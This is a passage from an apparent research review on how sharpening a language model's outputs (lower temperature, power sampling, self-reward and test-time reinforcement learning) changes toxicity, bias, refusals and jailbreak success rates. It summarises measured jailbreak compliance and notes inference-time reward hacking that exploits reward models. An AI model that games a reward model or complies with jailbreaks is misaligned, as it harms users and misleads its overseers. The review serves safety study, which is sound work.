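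In another test, Goodfire repeatedly asked the small model OLMo 2 1B to say something hurtful at different points in a stage of reinforcement learning. After 5% of the training, the model refused in all 50,000 ordinary attempts, but the amplified version complied about once in 25. By the end of the training, the model complied about once in 100 ordinary attempts, so the amplified samples had shown the change before it appeared in ordinary ones.

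Amplification needs access to the model from before the training, and it could miss harmful behaviour that the training did not change. These results also come from very small models and a few prompts, and many of the harmful responses were mild, such as a rude remark about a birthday party. Goodfire cautions that the method detects undesired behaviour but overestimates how often it occurs. A developer who finds such behaviour this way still has to measure its frequency with ordinary samples at the temperature users will get.

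## What pretrained models produce before safety training

A pretrained model's most likely response to a harmful or sensitive prompt depends on the text it learned from and on the wording of the prompt. Sharpening should generally make the model more insulting if that response is an insult, and should make it refuse more often if the response is an apology. After safety training, the most likely response to a harmful request is usually a refusal, so lowering the temperature tends to produce more refusals.

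### Toxic continuations of neutral and toxic openings

Early tests of how decoding affects harmful output used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and similar pretrained models. The researchers varied temperature, top-k and top-p. Top-k sampling allows only the k most likely tokens at each step, and top-p sampling allows only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Lowering k or p removes unlikely tokens, so it sharpens the distribution much as lowering the temperature does.

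In *Leashing the Inner Demons*, Xu, He and colleagues (2022) gave the language models GPT-2 Large and CTRL 5,000 neutral story prompts, such as a request for a happy story about a dog, and 5,000 highly toxic openings. An automatic classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. A lower temperature made the continuations less toxic after neutral prompts but more toxic after toxic openings. Xu and colleagues attribute this to toxic words being among the unlikely tokens after a neutral prompt but among the likely ones after a toxic opening.

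The prompt affected toxicity much more than the decoding setting did, at least over the range of k for which exact scores are reported. With k = 10, GPT-2's average toxicity was 0.22 after neutral prompts and 0.49 after toxic openings. Raising k to 40 lowered the average after toxic openings only to 0.47 and barely changed the average after neutral prompts. The reported rise in toxicity after neutral prompts presumably comes from larger values of k.

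GPT-2's continuations were also more toxic than its training text, which had an average score of 0.13. Xu and colleagues found that the model's probability was spread more evenly across tokens than in the training text, which makes rare toxic words more likely to appear. If this explains the higher toxicity, mild sharpening partly corrects an error in the model. But the comparison is loose because the training passages were not continuations of the same story prompts.

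They also tested beam search, which keeps several probable partial texts at each step and returns the one with the highest probability after adjusting for length. This is closer to sharpening whole responses than lowering the temperature is. After toxic openings, beam search made the output considerably more toxic, especially when it kept more candidates. Xu and colleagues also advise against it for creative writing, partly because of its relatively high toxicity. Searching for probable whole texts may therefore increase toxicity even where a lower temperature reduces it, although beam search is not the same as power sampling.

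### Less negative text but wider gaps between groups

A model can produce less negative text overall and still treat groups more unequally. Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, gave a small GPT-2 model and GPT-Neo 1.3B prompts that mentioned people of a particular gender, race, religion or sexual orientation. They generated 100 continuations for each prompt at each decoding setting, cut each to one sentence, and used automatic tools to count how many were negative in tone or portrayed the group unfavourably.

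Settings that produced more varied text also produced more negative text (with correlations above 0.83), but smaller gaps between groups. As the temperature rose from 0.4 to 0.9, the range tested, the share of GPT-2's sentences that portrayed women unfavourably increased from 15.6% to 28.1%, and the share for men increased from 26.6% to 32.9%. Sharpening therefore reduced unfavourable sentences about both, but widened the gap between them from 4.8 to 11 percentage points.

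Sharpening can make an unfavourable word less likely for two groups while widening the gap between them. Suppose a model chooses between a favourable and an unfavourable word, and gives the unfavourable one a probability of 30% for one group and 40% for the other. At temperature 1/2, these probabilities fall to about 16% and 31%, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 15. If the original probabilities were 45% and 55%, greedy decoding would never choose the unfavourable word for the first group and would always choose it for the second.

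The measured direction of bias can also change with the decoding setting. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (Akyürek, Kocyigit et al., 2022) found that GPT-2's ten-token continuations were more toxic for women than for men at temperature 1, but more toxic for men at temperature 0.6. Greedy decoding gave disproportionately lopsided results, as the calculation above would predict, but chance may have contributed because the greedy test used only one continuation per prompt instead of 20.

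Akyürek and colleagues' results for the much larger GPT-3 varied with the prompts and the classifier. On one set of prompts, with 30-token continuations, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 raised the ratio of toxicity for women to toxicity for men from 1.31 to 1.88. On another set, the ratio hardly changed (1.62 and 1.61). When they scored the second set with a different classifier, the ratio was 0.83 at both temperatures, which reverses the apparent direction of the bias.

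### How far results from GPT-2 carry over

Sharpening should still affect current pretrained models in the same basic way, because lowering the temperature still favours the tokens a model ranks highest. The effect sizes from the early tests probably do not carry over. Developers now filter training text more heavily and often include conversations with AI assistants, which can change which tokens a model ranks highest. The early tests also used short continuations and automatic classifiers that could give conflicting results about which group a model treated worse.

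Newer measurements give a better idea of current levels of harm, but they do not always show how sharpening affects them. For example, *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), a paper on pretraining models to be safer, reports a harmful-response rate of 9.89% for an ordinary pretrained model on a test called JB-Completions. That rate alone does not show whether sharpening would make harmful responses more or less common.

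Since GPT-2, people have increasingly tested pretrained models with requests instead of unfinished sentences. Many of these models refuse harmful requests, so the early results on toxic sentence openings are a poor guide to what sharpening would do.

### Refusals by models with no safety training

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in the forum post *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, sent 100 harmful instructions to three pretrained models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. On average, the models refused 48% of the instructions, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the pretrained models were not refusing indiscriminately. They counted refusals by looking for common opening phrases such as "I cannot", so the researchers may have missed some.

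The test used greedy decoding, which completely sharpens the next-token probabilities, and the models still refused almost half of the harmful requests. The other half did not necessarily receive harmful answers, since LLaMA 1 sometimes just repeated the instruction. Kissane and colleagues did not compare greedy decoding with ordinary sampling, so their results do not show whether sharpening raised or lowered the refusal rate.

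Later tests found similar behaviour in other pretrained models. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals by three of them. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) sampled eight responses from Olmo-3-7B to each of 200 unsafe prompts at temperature 0.6. The rates below come from different sets of prompts, so they can't be used to rank the models reliably.

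| Pretrained model | Source of harmful prompts | Refusal rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B (average) | JailbreakBench | 48% | Kissane and colleagues |
| Llama-3-8B | BeaverTails | 48.0% | Yu and colleagues |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | BeaverTails | 35.2% | Yu and colleagues |
| Mistral-7B | BeaverTails | 15.6% | Yu and colleagues |
| Olmo-3-7B | XSTest | 56.3% | Wang and colleagues |

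Refusal rates alone do not show how much harm a pretrained model would do. On HarmBench, another collection of requests, Yu and colleagues measured harmful-response rates of 48.4% for Llama-3-8B, 32.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B and 42.1% for Mistral-7B. Llama-3-8B had both the highest refusal rate and the highest harmful-response rate of the three, although the two rates come from different prompts. For Olmo-3-7B, 27.3% of responses to unsafe prompts were harmful, and about one response in six was neither a refusal nor harmful.

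No single kind of response dominates in most of these models, so sharpening will probably shift responses to different prompts in different directions. Wang and colleagues ranked Olmo-3-7B's most probable openings, of up to three tokens, on a separate set of unsafe prompts. An agreeable opening came second and "I'm sorry" came sixth. The apology's rank is misleadingly low because two of the openings above it, "I" and "I'm", are its own first words. The ranking also averages over prompts that differ, so a lower temperature could make the model refuse a request about violence more often and answer one about fraud more often.

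The first words of a response can greatly affect how often a pretrained model produces harmful content. When Wang and colleagues supplied these words for Olmo-3-7B, two openings that differed only in spacing and punctuation gave harmful-response rates of 0.2% and 42.4%. The effects did not carry over consistently to pretrained Qwen models. A small change in which opening a model prefers could therefore determine whether sharpening makes it safer or more harmful, and sharpening could affect different models in opposite ways.

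### Where the refusals come from

One likely source is chatbot output that ends up in pretraining data. Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 appeared after ChatGPT, so their training data may include ChatGPT conversations. Developers also add assistant-style text deliberately. Commenters on the post by Kissane and colleagues quote the technical report for Qwen2, a successor to Qwen 1.5, which describes adding instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models to the pretraining data.

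Filtering may also contribute. Gemma 2's developers removed some unsafe text from its pretraining data. If a filter removes many harmful answers but leaves refusals, refusals become relatively more likely. This is a plausible explanation for Gemma 2, but nobody in the discussion tested it by training the same model with and without the filter.

LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests even though its training text predates ChatGPT, so chatbot conversations in the training data cannot explain all refusals. Its refusals were usually short and blunt, while its chat version gave long moral explanations. One commenter suggests that people on the internet often say they can't help with something because they don't know how. A model could learn to do the same without any examples of safety training.

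The role that the prompt gives the model also affects how often it refuses. One commenter gave Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data are public, harmful requests followed by the label "Assistant", and it refused 13% of them. When the commenter added an introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were "incompetent", meaning that the model claimed not to understand or to be unable to help. Another commenter remarked that a model would probably predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". Sharpening a pretrained model would therefore sharpen its predictions of what the character described in the prompt would say.

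Olmo-3-7B offers more direct evidence about training data because its developers published that data. Wang and colleagues collected 1,800 documents containing paragraphs that began "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI" from its pretraining and mid-training sources. When they made the model open with an apology, its internal activity became more similar to its activity on this refusal text. This is a correlation, and they did not retrain the model without these documents to see whether the refusals disappeared.

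In an experiment on reasoning, replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout a mid-training dataset made "Chicken" an effective opening for solving mathematics problems. Accuracy with that opening rose from 2.4% to 37.2%. Training text can therefore make an arbitrary opening strongly influence what follows. The same process could explain why opening with an apology leads to a refusal, but the experiment did not test refusals.

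At least some refusals by pretrained models are real responses to harmful content. Kissane and colleagues calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless instructions. Adding this difference to the activity of the pretrained models raised their refusal rates above 88%. Removing it almost eliminated refusals in Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 but did not work on LLaMA 1. In Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, chat training seems to have strengthened an existing mechanism.

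### When apparent safety is inability

A model can also score well on a safety test because it cannot produce a useful harmful answer. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) gave a model 500 harmful prompts in Hausa, a West African language, before training it further. An automated judge counted all 500 responses as refusals, but rated 96.2% of them as low quality and only 0.4% as high quality. The model often failed to engage with the prompt at all.

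Lemofouet and colleagues call Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the "base model", but it is already instruction-tuned. Their result therefore shows how inability can look like safety, but it does not measure a model that has only been pretrained.

The test's design also contributed to the perfect score. The judge could only label responses to harmful prompts "safe" or "unsafe", so any harmless nonsense counted as a refusal. All four versions that Lemofouet and colleagues trained further also scored 100%, although their fluency varied considerably. Inability may not be the whole explanation, because the original model did better on ordinary Hausa prompts, although the judge still rated 73% of those responses as low quality. Some of the poor refusals may be the result of safety training, but badly worded because the model's Hausa was weak.

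Pretrained models have more ways to fail like this, even in English. Pythia 12B often produced nonsense, and LLaMA 1 sometimes repeated the request. In a test that counts only harmful responses, a model that fails in these ways looks safer than one that understands and answers the request.

Sharpening might remove some of the accidental safety that comes from a pretrained model's incoherence. This is an inference from sharpening's effects on other tasks, and no experiment has shown it for harmful requests. Power sampling raised the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B's scores on every benchmark Karan and Du tried, so it can make a pretrained model more competent. If a model fails because it produces different nonsense each time, sharpening should favour coherent responses, including harmful ones, that are more probable than any single nonsense response.

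Olmo-3-7B's harmful-response rate would rise from 27.3% to about 33% if sharpening removed every response that was neither harmful nor a refusal and kept the ratio of harmful responses to refusals the same. If the responses that were neither all became harmful instead, the rate would rise to about 44%. These figures only illustrate the possible scale. Some of those responses were presumably sensible, safe answers that sharpening might preserve, and the ratio of harmful responses to refusals would probably change too.

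Other kinds of inability could persist after sharpening or become more common. A stock phrase such as "Sorry, I don't know how to do that" is short and predictable, so the power distribution should favour it over a long answer. If a model's most probable response is to repeat the request, sharpening will make it do so more often.

No published study appears to have applied power sampling to harmful prompts with a pretrained model, although Karan and Du, and Talwar and colleagues, used it on pretrained Qwen models for other tasks. The refusal rates under greedy decoding are the nearest substitute, but they could underestimate or overestimate how often power sampling would produce a refusal. Even when greedy decoding starts a long harmful answer, the most probable complete response may be a short refusal. When it produces an apology, the probability of an apology may be spread over so many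 wordings that one short harmful reply is more probable than any of them.

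## Sharpening by training a model on its own answers

The samplers described so far leave a model's weights unchanged, so a developer can stop sharpening at any time. Developers can also train a model to give sharpened responses directly, for example by reinforcement learning with the starting model's own log-probability as the reward. One group has measured how a related method, which trains a model on its own majority votes, affects harmful responses.

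### How reinforcement learning leads to the power distribution

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a given prompt, let $p$ be the starting model's distribution, $q$ the trained model's distribution and $r(x)$ the reward for response $x$. Training then tries to maximise

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}[r(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right].$$

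The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and β sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best $q$, we can define

$$q^\star(x) = \frac{p(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}}{Z},$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for $r(x)$ and substituting the result into the objective gives

$$J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, q^\star).$$

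The first term does not depend on $q$, and the second is highest when $q = q^\star$. The best distribution is therefore the starting model's, with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$.

Now let the reward be the starting model's log-probability, $r(x) = \log p(x)$. The multiplier becomes $p(x)^{1/\beta}$, so

$$q^\star(x) \propto p(x)^{1 + 1/\beta}.$$

Tomihari and Sato (2026) prove in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* that this is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. A penalty of β = 1 gives α = 2, and a weaker penalty of β = 1/3 gives α = 4. Talwar and colleagues derive the same result with the reward $\beta(\alpha-1)\log p(x)$, which lets a developer choose α and β separately. They used this reward to train the models discussed earlier, including the pretrained model that collapsed into short responses.

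The penalty limits how far training moves the model, but it does not favour safe responses. Whether harm rises depends on how harmfulness and log-probability vary together. Tomihari and Sato show that as α grows, the average of any other reward changes at a rate equal to its covariance with log-probability under the sharpened distribution. They apply this to correctness, but we can also apply it to harm by giving harmful responses a score of 1 and safe ones a score of 0. The harmful share $\pi_\alpha(H)$ then changes at the rate

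$$\frac{d\,\pi_\alpha(H)}{d\alpha} = \pi_\alpha(H)\,\pi_\alpha(S)\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[\log p \mid H] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[\log p \mid S]\Big).$$

The earlier rule for mild sharpening, which compares the average log-probabilities of harmful and safe responses, therefore holds at every α if we take the averages under the distribution already sharpened to that α.

Tomihari and Sato tested the covariance rule on MATH500 with artificial rewards, some of which rose with log-probability and some of which fell. The change produced by power sampling grew roughly linearly with the covariance. They measured log-probability per token rather than per response, so the result supports the general pattern more than the exact formula.

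### Writing sharpening into the weights

A developer can also skip reinforcement learning, run a power sampler once on a set of questions, and train the model to imitate the sampled answers. Tomihari and Sato did this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 500 training problems. With ordinary sampling, the trained model scored 64.3% on MATH500, up from 50.8% before training. At temperature 1/4, it scored 72.2%, about the same as the original model's 71.4% with power sampling.

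On-policy power distillation, which *Sharpen Without Search* introduced in October 2026, instead trains the model on answers it writes as training proceeds. The model writes 16 candidate answers to each question, and a frozen copy of the starting model scores them. Candidates that the power distribution favours then count more in the model's update. After 300 training steps on school mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 73.3% of a 200-problem sample of MATH500 with ordinary sampling, up from 50.3%. With one low-temperature response per question, the trained model achieved 94% of the improvement that the starting model gained from 16 candidates per question.

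Anyone who uses such a model gets the sharpened behaviour at ordinary settings, and the effect can extend beyond the subject of the training. Four models trained only on mathematics gained 3.5 to 5.3 percentage points on HumanEval's programming tasks. If sharpening also spreads to harmful requests, training on harmless questions could change how often a model refuses. *Sharpen Without Search* evaluates mathematics and programming, so it does not show whether this happens.

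Another of its measurements suggests that sharpening could spread unevenly. Training sharpened a smaller model by an exponent of about 2.0 on text it had written itself, but only about 1.2 on text written by the original version. A safety test that supplies the first part of a response might therefore detect less sharpening than one that lets the model write the whole response.

### Adding a safety reward

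The log-probability reward contains no information about harm, but a developer can add a separate safety reward $r(x)$. Putting $\beta(\alpha-1)\log p(x) + r(x)$ into the general solution gives the target

$$q^\star(x) \propto p(x)^\alpha\, e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

For a given α and β, safety can enter this formula only through $r$ or $p$. If the reward is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels out, and the starting model alone determines which responses sharpening makes more likely.

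Subtracting a penalty $c$ from the reward for every harmful response, but not for safe ones, multiplies the odds of harm by $e^{-c/\beta}$. In the earlier insult example, the starting model produced the insult 20% of the time. Without sharpening, a penalty of $c/\beta \approx 3.2$ reduces this to 1%. With α = 4, the same penalty leaves the insult at 39%, and reducing it to 1% takes $c/\beta \approx 7.4$.

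The order of training matters a great deal here. If the developer applies the penalty of 3.2 first and then sharpens the safer model, the target becomes

$$\left(p(x)\, e^{r(x)/\beta}\right)^\alpha = p(x)^\alpha\, e^{\alpha r(x)/\beta}.$$

Because the safety reward is applied before sharpening, sharpening now multiplies the safety penalty by four as well, and the insult's share falls to about 0.004%. The harmful share was 39% when the same reward acted alongside sharpening. Real safety training lowers the probability of harmful responses less evenly, so sharpening could still make a harmful response more likely if the training missed it.

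A reward can also be added when the model is used. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, study the same target, which they call the "tempered and tilted" distribution. (They multiply the reward by a number they call β, where the formula above divides by β.) In the simplest version of their method, the system draws several ordinary responses from the model and scores each with a reward model. It then picks one with probability proportional to

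$$\exp\big((\alpha - 1)\log p(x) + r(x)/\beta\big).$$

As in the weighted votes described earlier, ordinary sampling supplies the remaining factor of $p(x)$. The gap between this procedure and the target shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of candidates.

Like the other samplers, this procedure cannot return a response that it never draws, so no reward can help if every candidate is harmful. Reward models also make mistakes, and strong optimisation can exploit them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes cases in which choosing responses with increasingly high scores improves true quality at first but then reduces it. A sharpened model could be particularly exposed if the reward model fails to recognise a common insult as harmful, because sharpening would then favour the insult for its high probability with no penalty to offset this.

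Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino reduce this risk by using a small set of responses whose true quality is known to adjust the weights on log-probability and reward. They tested the method on picture-based science questions and school mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Using it for safety would require reliable judgements of which responses are harmful.

### Test-time reinforcement learning with harmful prompts

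*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) measured both reasoning and harmful responses while models trained on their own majority votes. In test-time reinforcement learning, a model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the correct answers. It writes many responses to each question, and the most common final answer becomes the label. Responses with that answer receive a reward of 1, and the others receive 0.

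This resembles sharpening because the model reinforces its own preferences, but it does not train the model towards the power distribution. Experiments by Yang and colleagues showed that the power distribution can favour a different answer from a vote. Khattar and colleagues also set the penalty for moving away from the starting model to zero, so the formula for the ideal result does not describe their runs exactly, although stopping after a few hundred steps limited how far the models could move.

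They trained five instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), with 64 votes per prompt. They used a separate model, Llama Guard 3, to judge harmfulness on three collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. One collection, which they call Llama artifacts, contains prompts written to defeat Llama-3-8B.

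In 250 steps of training on mathematics alone, the models' AMC scores rose by about 5 to 14 percentage points. Their harmful-response rates changed little in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and jailbreak collection, by between −6 and +2 points. The exception was Llama-3.2-3B on WildJailbreak, where the rate fell from 35% to 5%.

These results count against the idea that sharpening must amplify harm as effectively as it improves mathematics, at least for instruction-tuned models sharpened only on mathematics. They don't cover training that includes harmful requests, so Khattar and colleagues also added jailbreak prompts to the mathematics problems, six for every ten problems. In a separate experiment, they added 50 ordinary instructions instead of jailbreak prompts. The table shows how often the models gave harmful responses, before and after training, to jailbreaks that were not in the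 training mix.

| Model | Mathematics only: JailbreakV-28k | Jailbreaks added: JailbreakV-28k | Jailbreaks added: WildJailbreak | Jailbreaks added: Llama artifacts | Ordinary instructions added: JailbreakV-28k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27% → 24% | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% | 27% → 38% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 22% → 21% | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% | 22% → 25% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9% → 7% | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% | 9% → 22% |
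| Llama-3.2-3B | 5% → 4% | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% | 4% → 20% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1% → 1% | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% | 1% → 3% |

Adding jailbreak prompts to the training data lowered the harmful-response rate in 13 of 15 cases. Small changes are hard to interpret because the starting rate for the same model and collection differs by up to 18 points between experiments. It is also unclear how much of the fall for Llama-3.2-3B on WildJailbreak came from the added prompts, since the rate fell further when the model trained on mathematics alone.

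Adding ordinary instructions instead raised the rate in all five models. The increases for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B are too small to draw much from, but the other three range from 11 to 16 points. Khattar and colleagues suggest that the models became more compliant in general because they were rewarded for following instructions. This is plausible because a model answers nearly all ordinary instructions, so almost every rewarded response is compliant.

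Mixed training also reduced the benefit for reasoning. For these tests, Khattar and colleagues extended training to 350 steps so that the models would train on about as many mathematics problems as before. In all 15 cases with added jailbreaks, the final AMC score was 1.5 to 14 points lower than after training on mathematics alone. In eight of them, it was also lower than before training. Adding ordinary instructions also reduced the gains for all five models, although by only 0.4 points for the smallest model.

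Some models had begun to reuse stock phrases. Llama-3.2-1B often called a problem a classic and gave 0 as the answer, whatever the question. After training with WildJailbreak or Llama artifacts, it solved only 1.2% of the AMC problems, so its harmful-response rates of 1% and 0% may partly reflect a broken model. Qwen2.5-0.5B is better evidence that a model can learn to refuse in this way. Its harmful-response rate on Llama artifacts fell from 74% to 0%, but it still scored 13.3% on AMC, compared with 14.8% after training on mathematics alone. Khattar and colleagues did not measure whether the models also refused more harmless requests.

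### Which behaviour the vote reinforces

Khattar and colleagues conclude that this training reinforces whichever behaviour dominates on the added prompts. In the 12 cases in which the model began mostly harmless, the harmful-response rate fell in 11 and stayed at 1% in the other. These results fit the conclusion well, but we would also expect them if the vote simply favoured refusals.

The three cases that began mostly harmful are a better test, and only one clearly supports the conclusion. Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 82% to 94% on Llama artifacts, but Qwen2.5-0.5B fell from 74% to 0% on the same collection, and Llama-3-8B barely changed, going from 90% to 88%.

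Their explanation for why safety increased more than harmfulness also suggests a better rule. The training program labels each response with its last token. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways and harmful answers in many, so refusals share a label more often. This resembles the effective-number argument for the power distribution, except that here the spread of labels matters rather than the spread of complete responses.

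For example, suppose a model with a harmful-response rate of 74% gives 64 responses to a prompt, of which 47 are harmful and 17 are refusals. If all the refusals end with the same token and no harmful ending appears more than 16 times, the refusal label wins the vote and the less common behaviour is rewarded. At a harmful-response rate of 82%, the model would give only about 12 refusals, so a harmful ending that appeared 13 times would win.

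The vote therefore reinforces the most common label, which can differ from the most common behaviour. This could explain why the two Qwen models moved in opposite directions, but Khattar and colleagues do not report which endings won the vote. The averages may also hide a split between prompts that a model always refuses and prompts that it always answers.

They also tried giving every response without a number the same empty label. In preliminary tests, this often increased the shift towards safety, although not consistently across models and collections. The new labels might still favour refusals, which rarely contain numbers, over harmful instructions, which often come as numbered steps. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict their explanation, even though harmful answers without numbers would now share a label with refusals.

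Another test supports the idea that votes on the harmful prompts caused the changes. When Khattar and colleagues gave a reward only if the winning label was a number, Qwen2.5-0.5B no longer became safer on JailbreakV-28k but kept its gains in mathematics. The method used to read the final answer can therefore determine whether this training makes a model refuse more.

### Whether reinforcement learning only sharpens

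Most reinforcement learning for reasoning uses an outside check of correctness instead of a vote or a log-probability. Researchers disagree about whether this training does more than sharpen the starting model. The answer matters for safety because a method that only sharpens would depend heavily on the responses the starting model already prefers.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that current reinforcement learning methods mainly make existing abilities more reliable. They compared models before and after training by counting the problems each solved at least once in $k$ attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a pretrained 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems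 than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

Lucky guesses could produce such a result, so Yue and colleagues also checked the reasoning behind some of the correct answers. The pretrained model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely solved. The trained models' responses were also already fairly probable under the starting models. Yue and colleagues conclude that the starting model sets the limit on what reinforcement learning achieves in practice. Training on a stronger model's responses, by contrast, can teach new ways of reasoning.

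In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues accepted part of this account. They gave Qwen3-4B up to 256 attempts at each of 120 AIME problems and saw the same catch-up. They also tested the hybrid described earlier, in which the trained model supplies about 4% of the tokens and the pretrained model supplies the rest.

| Model | Solved with 1 attempt | Solved within 16 attempts | Solved within 256 attempts |
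|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained Qwen3-4B | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

At 256 attempts, the hybrid's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the pretrained model falls just short of significance. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have taught the trained model useful choices, which its lack of variety partly hides. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not show that reinforcement learning creates solutions the pretrained model could never reach. Tomihari and Sato also cite work by Liu and colleagues in which models given much longer reinforcement learning beat their starting models even with many attempts.

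Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "sharpening". Yue and colleagues use the idea broadly, for any training that makes responses the model could already give more frequent. Sharpening to the power distribution is much narrower, because it never changes which of two responses is more probable. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues are strong evidence against this narrower account on hard problems, where power sampling recovered little of the gain and the useful tokens were often not the ones the pretrained model rated most probable. Much of the broader account is still consistent with their results.

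An outside reward can make a less probable response the more probable one. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request once in 1,000 attempts, and the developer gives refusals a reward of 1 and other responses 0, with β = 0.1. Training to the optimum would multiply the odds of refusal by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the model would refuse about 96% of the time. Sharpening would not do this at any value of α if each refusal were less probable than the typical harmful response.

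In practice, the model must produce a refusal before training can reward it. If it trains on groups of 16 responses, only about 1.6% of the groups for this request will contain a refusal. The other groups give no learning signal because every response in them gets the same reward. *Sharpen Without Search* reports that this happened in 39% of groups even in a run on ordinary mathematics.

If the account by Yue and colleagues carries over to safety, reinforcement learning can make refusals reliable only where the starting model already refuses often enough for refusals to appear during training. This limit may matter little for common harmful requests in English, since the pretrained models tested earlier refused about 16% to 56% of them. It could matter more for unusual requests or for languages in which the model rarely refuses. The harmful responses that the model could give before training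 might also remain possible, but rarer.

The results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that post-training can greatly change a model's behaviour by changing only a few choices. Making the pretrained model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Refusals also depend heavily on their first few words, so changing them slightly could have a large effect on safety. However, neither group tested harmful requests. Training that changes so few choices might also be easy to undo.

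The limit that Yue and colleagues describe applies to reinforcement learning, not to all post-training. Instruction tuning can train a model on refusals written by people or other models, including refusals it would almost never have produced itself. A developer can use such examples to make refusals common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

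## Aligning the base model before it is sharpened

Ji and colleagues advise people to use their sampler only on models that have had "rigorous safety filtering or instruction tuning". Safety filtering removes harmful text from the training data, which limits what a model learns, but a filtered model might still agree to write a scam message. Instruction tuning mainly changes how a model responds to requests, so the model might still know a dangerous procedure that it declines to describe.

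Instruction tuning also gives limited protection if the training examples leave out safety. In *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tuned three pretrained Qwen3 models on 9,000 ordinary examples with no safety prompts, using answers the models wrote themselves. Under greedy decoding, the tuned models gave harmful responses to 12% to 26% of harmful requests, compared with 25% to 34% before tuning. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the training answers instead, the rates after tuning were 20% to 37%, and the smallest model became more harmful than before tuning.

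Developers can also intervene earlier, during pretraining or mid-training. They can try to remove harmful responses from the model, make them less probable, or teach the model a safe response that is probable enough for sharpening to favor it. Making harmful responses less probable may not be enough by itself, because sharpening still raises their share whenever a typical harmful response is more probable than a typical safe one. No study of these methods appears to have used power sampling, so we can only infer how the two would interact. Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout, so their results are the most direct evidence about low temperatures.

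### Filtering hazardous and toxic text

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that rigorous filtering can leave a model ignorant of a chosen technical topic. Sharpening should not be able to supply knowledge that the model never acquired.

But a model can sometimes work out facts that a filter has removed. *Beyond Safe Data* demonstrates this with 135-million-parameter models in an artificial world of drugs and outcomes. Saying that drug B causes heart failure counts as harmless, since a patient might need the warning, but naming drug B to someone who wants to cause heart failure counts as harmful. The researchers removed all the harmful text from the training data and taught the model to refuse harmful requests. When they supplied the first token of the response, the model still gave a correct harmful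 answer 30.6% of the time, presumably by reversing the warnings it had read. Removing the warnings as well brought this rate close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

Sharpening could strengthen a fact that a model has inferred in this way if the inference makes the right drug the model's most probable answer. Filtering therefore protects against sharpening only if it also removes the facts that would let the model infer the answer, and many of those facts belong in a medical textbook. This evidence comes from tiny models and one-step inferences, and a long laboratory procedure would be much harder to reconstruct.

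Filters for toxic text usually make abuse rarer without eliminating it. In the earlier football forum example, a pretrained model produced a stock insult 20% of the time, and the power distribution with α = 4 raised this to 94%. If a filter removed nine in ten copies of the insult from the training data and the model's probabilities fell to match, ordinary sampling would produce the insult about 2.4% of the time, and the power distribution only 0.16%. Sharpening would now make the insult rarer still, because each civil reply would be more probable than the insult.

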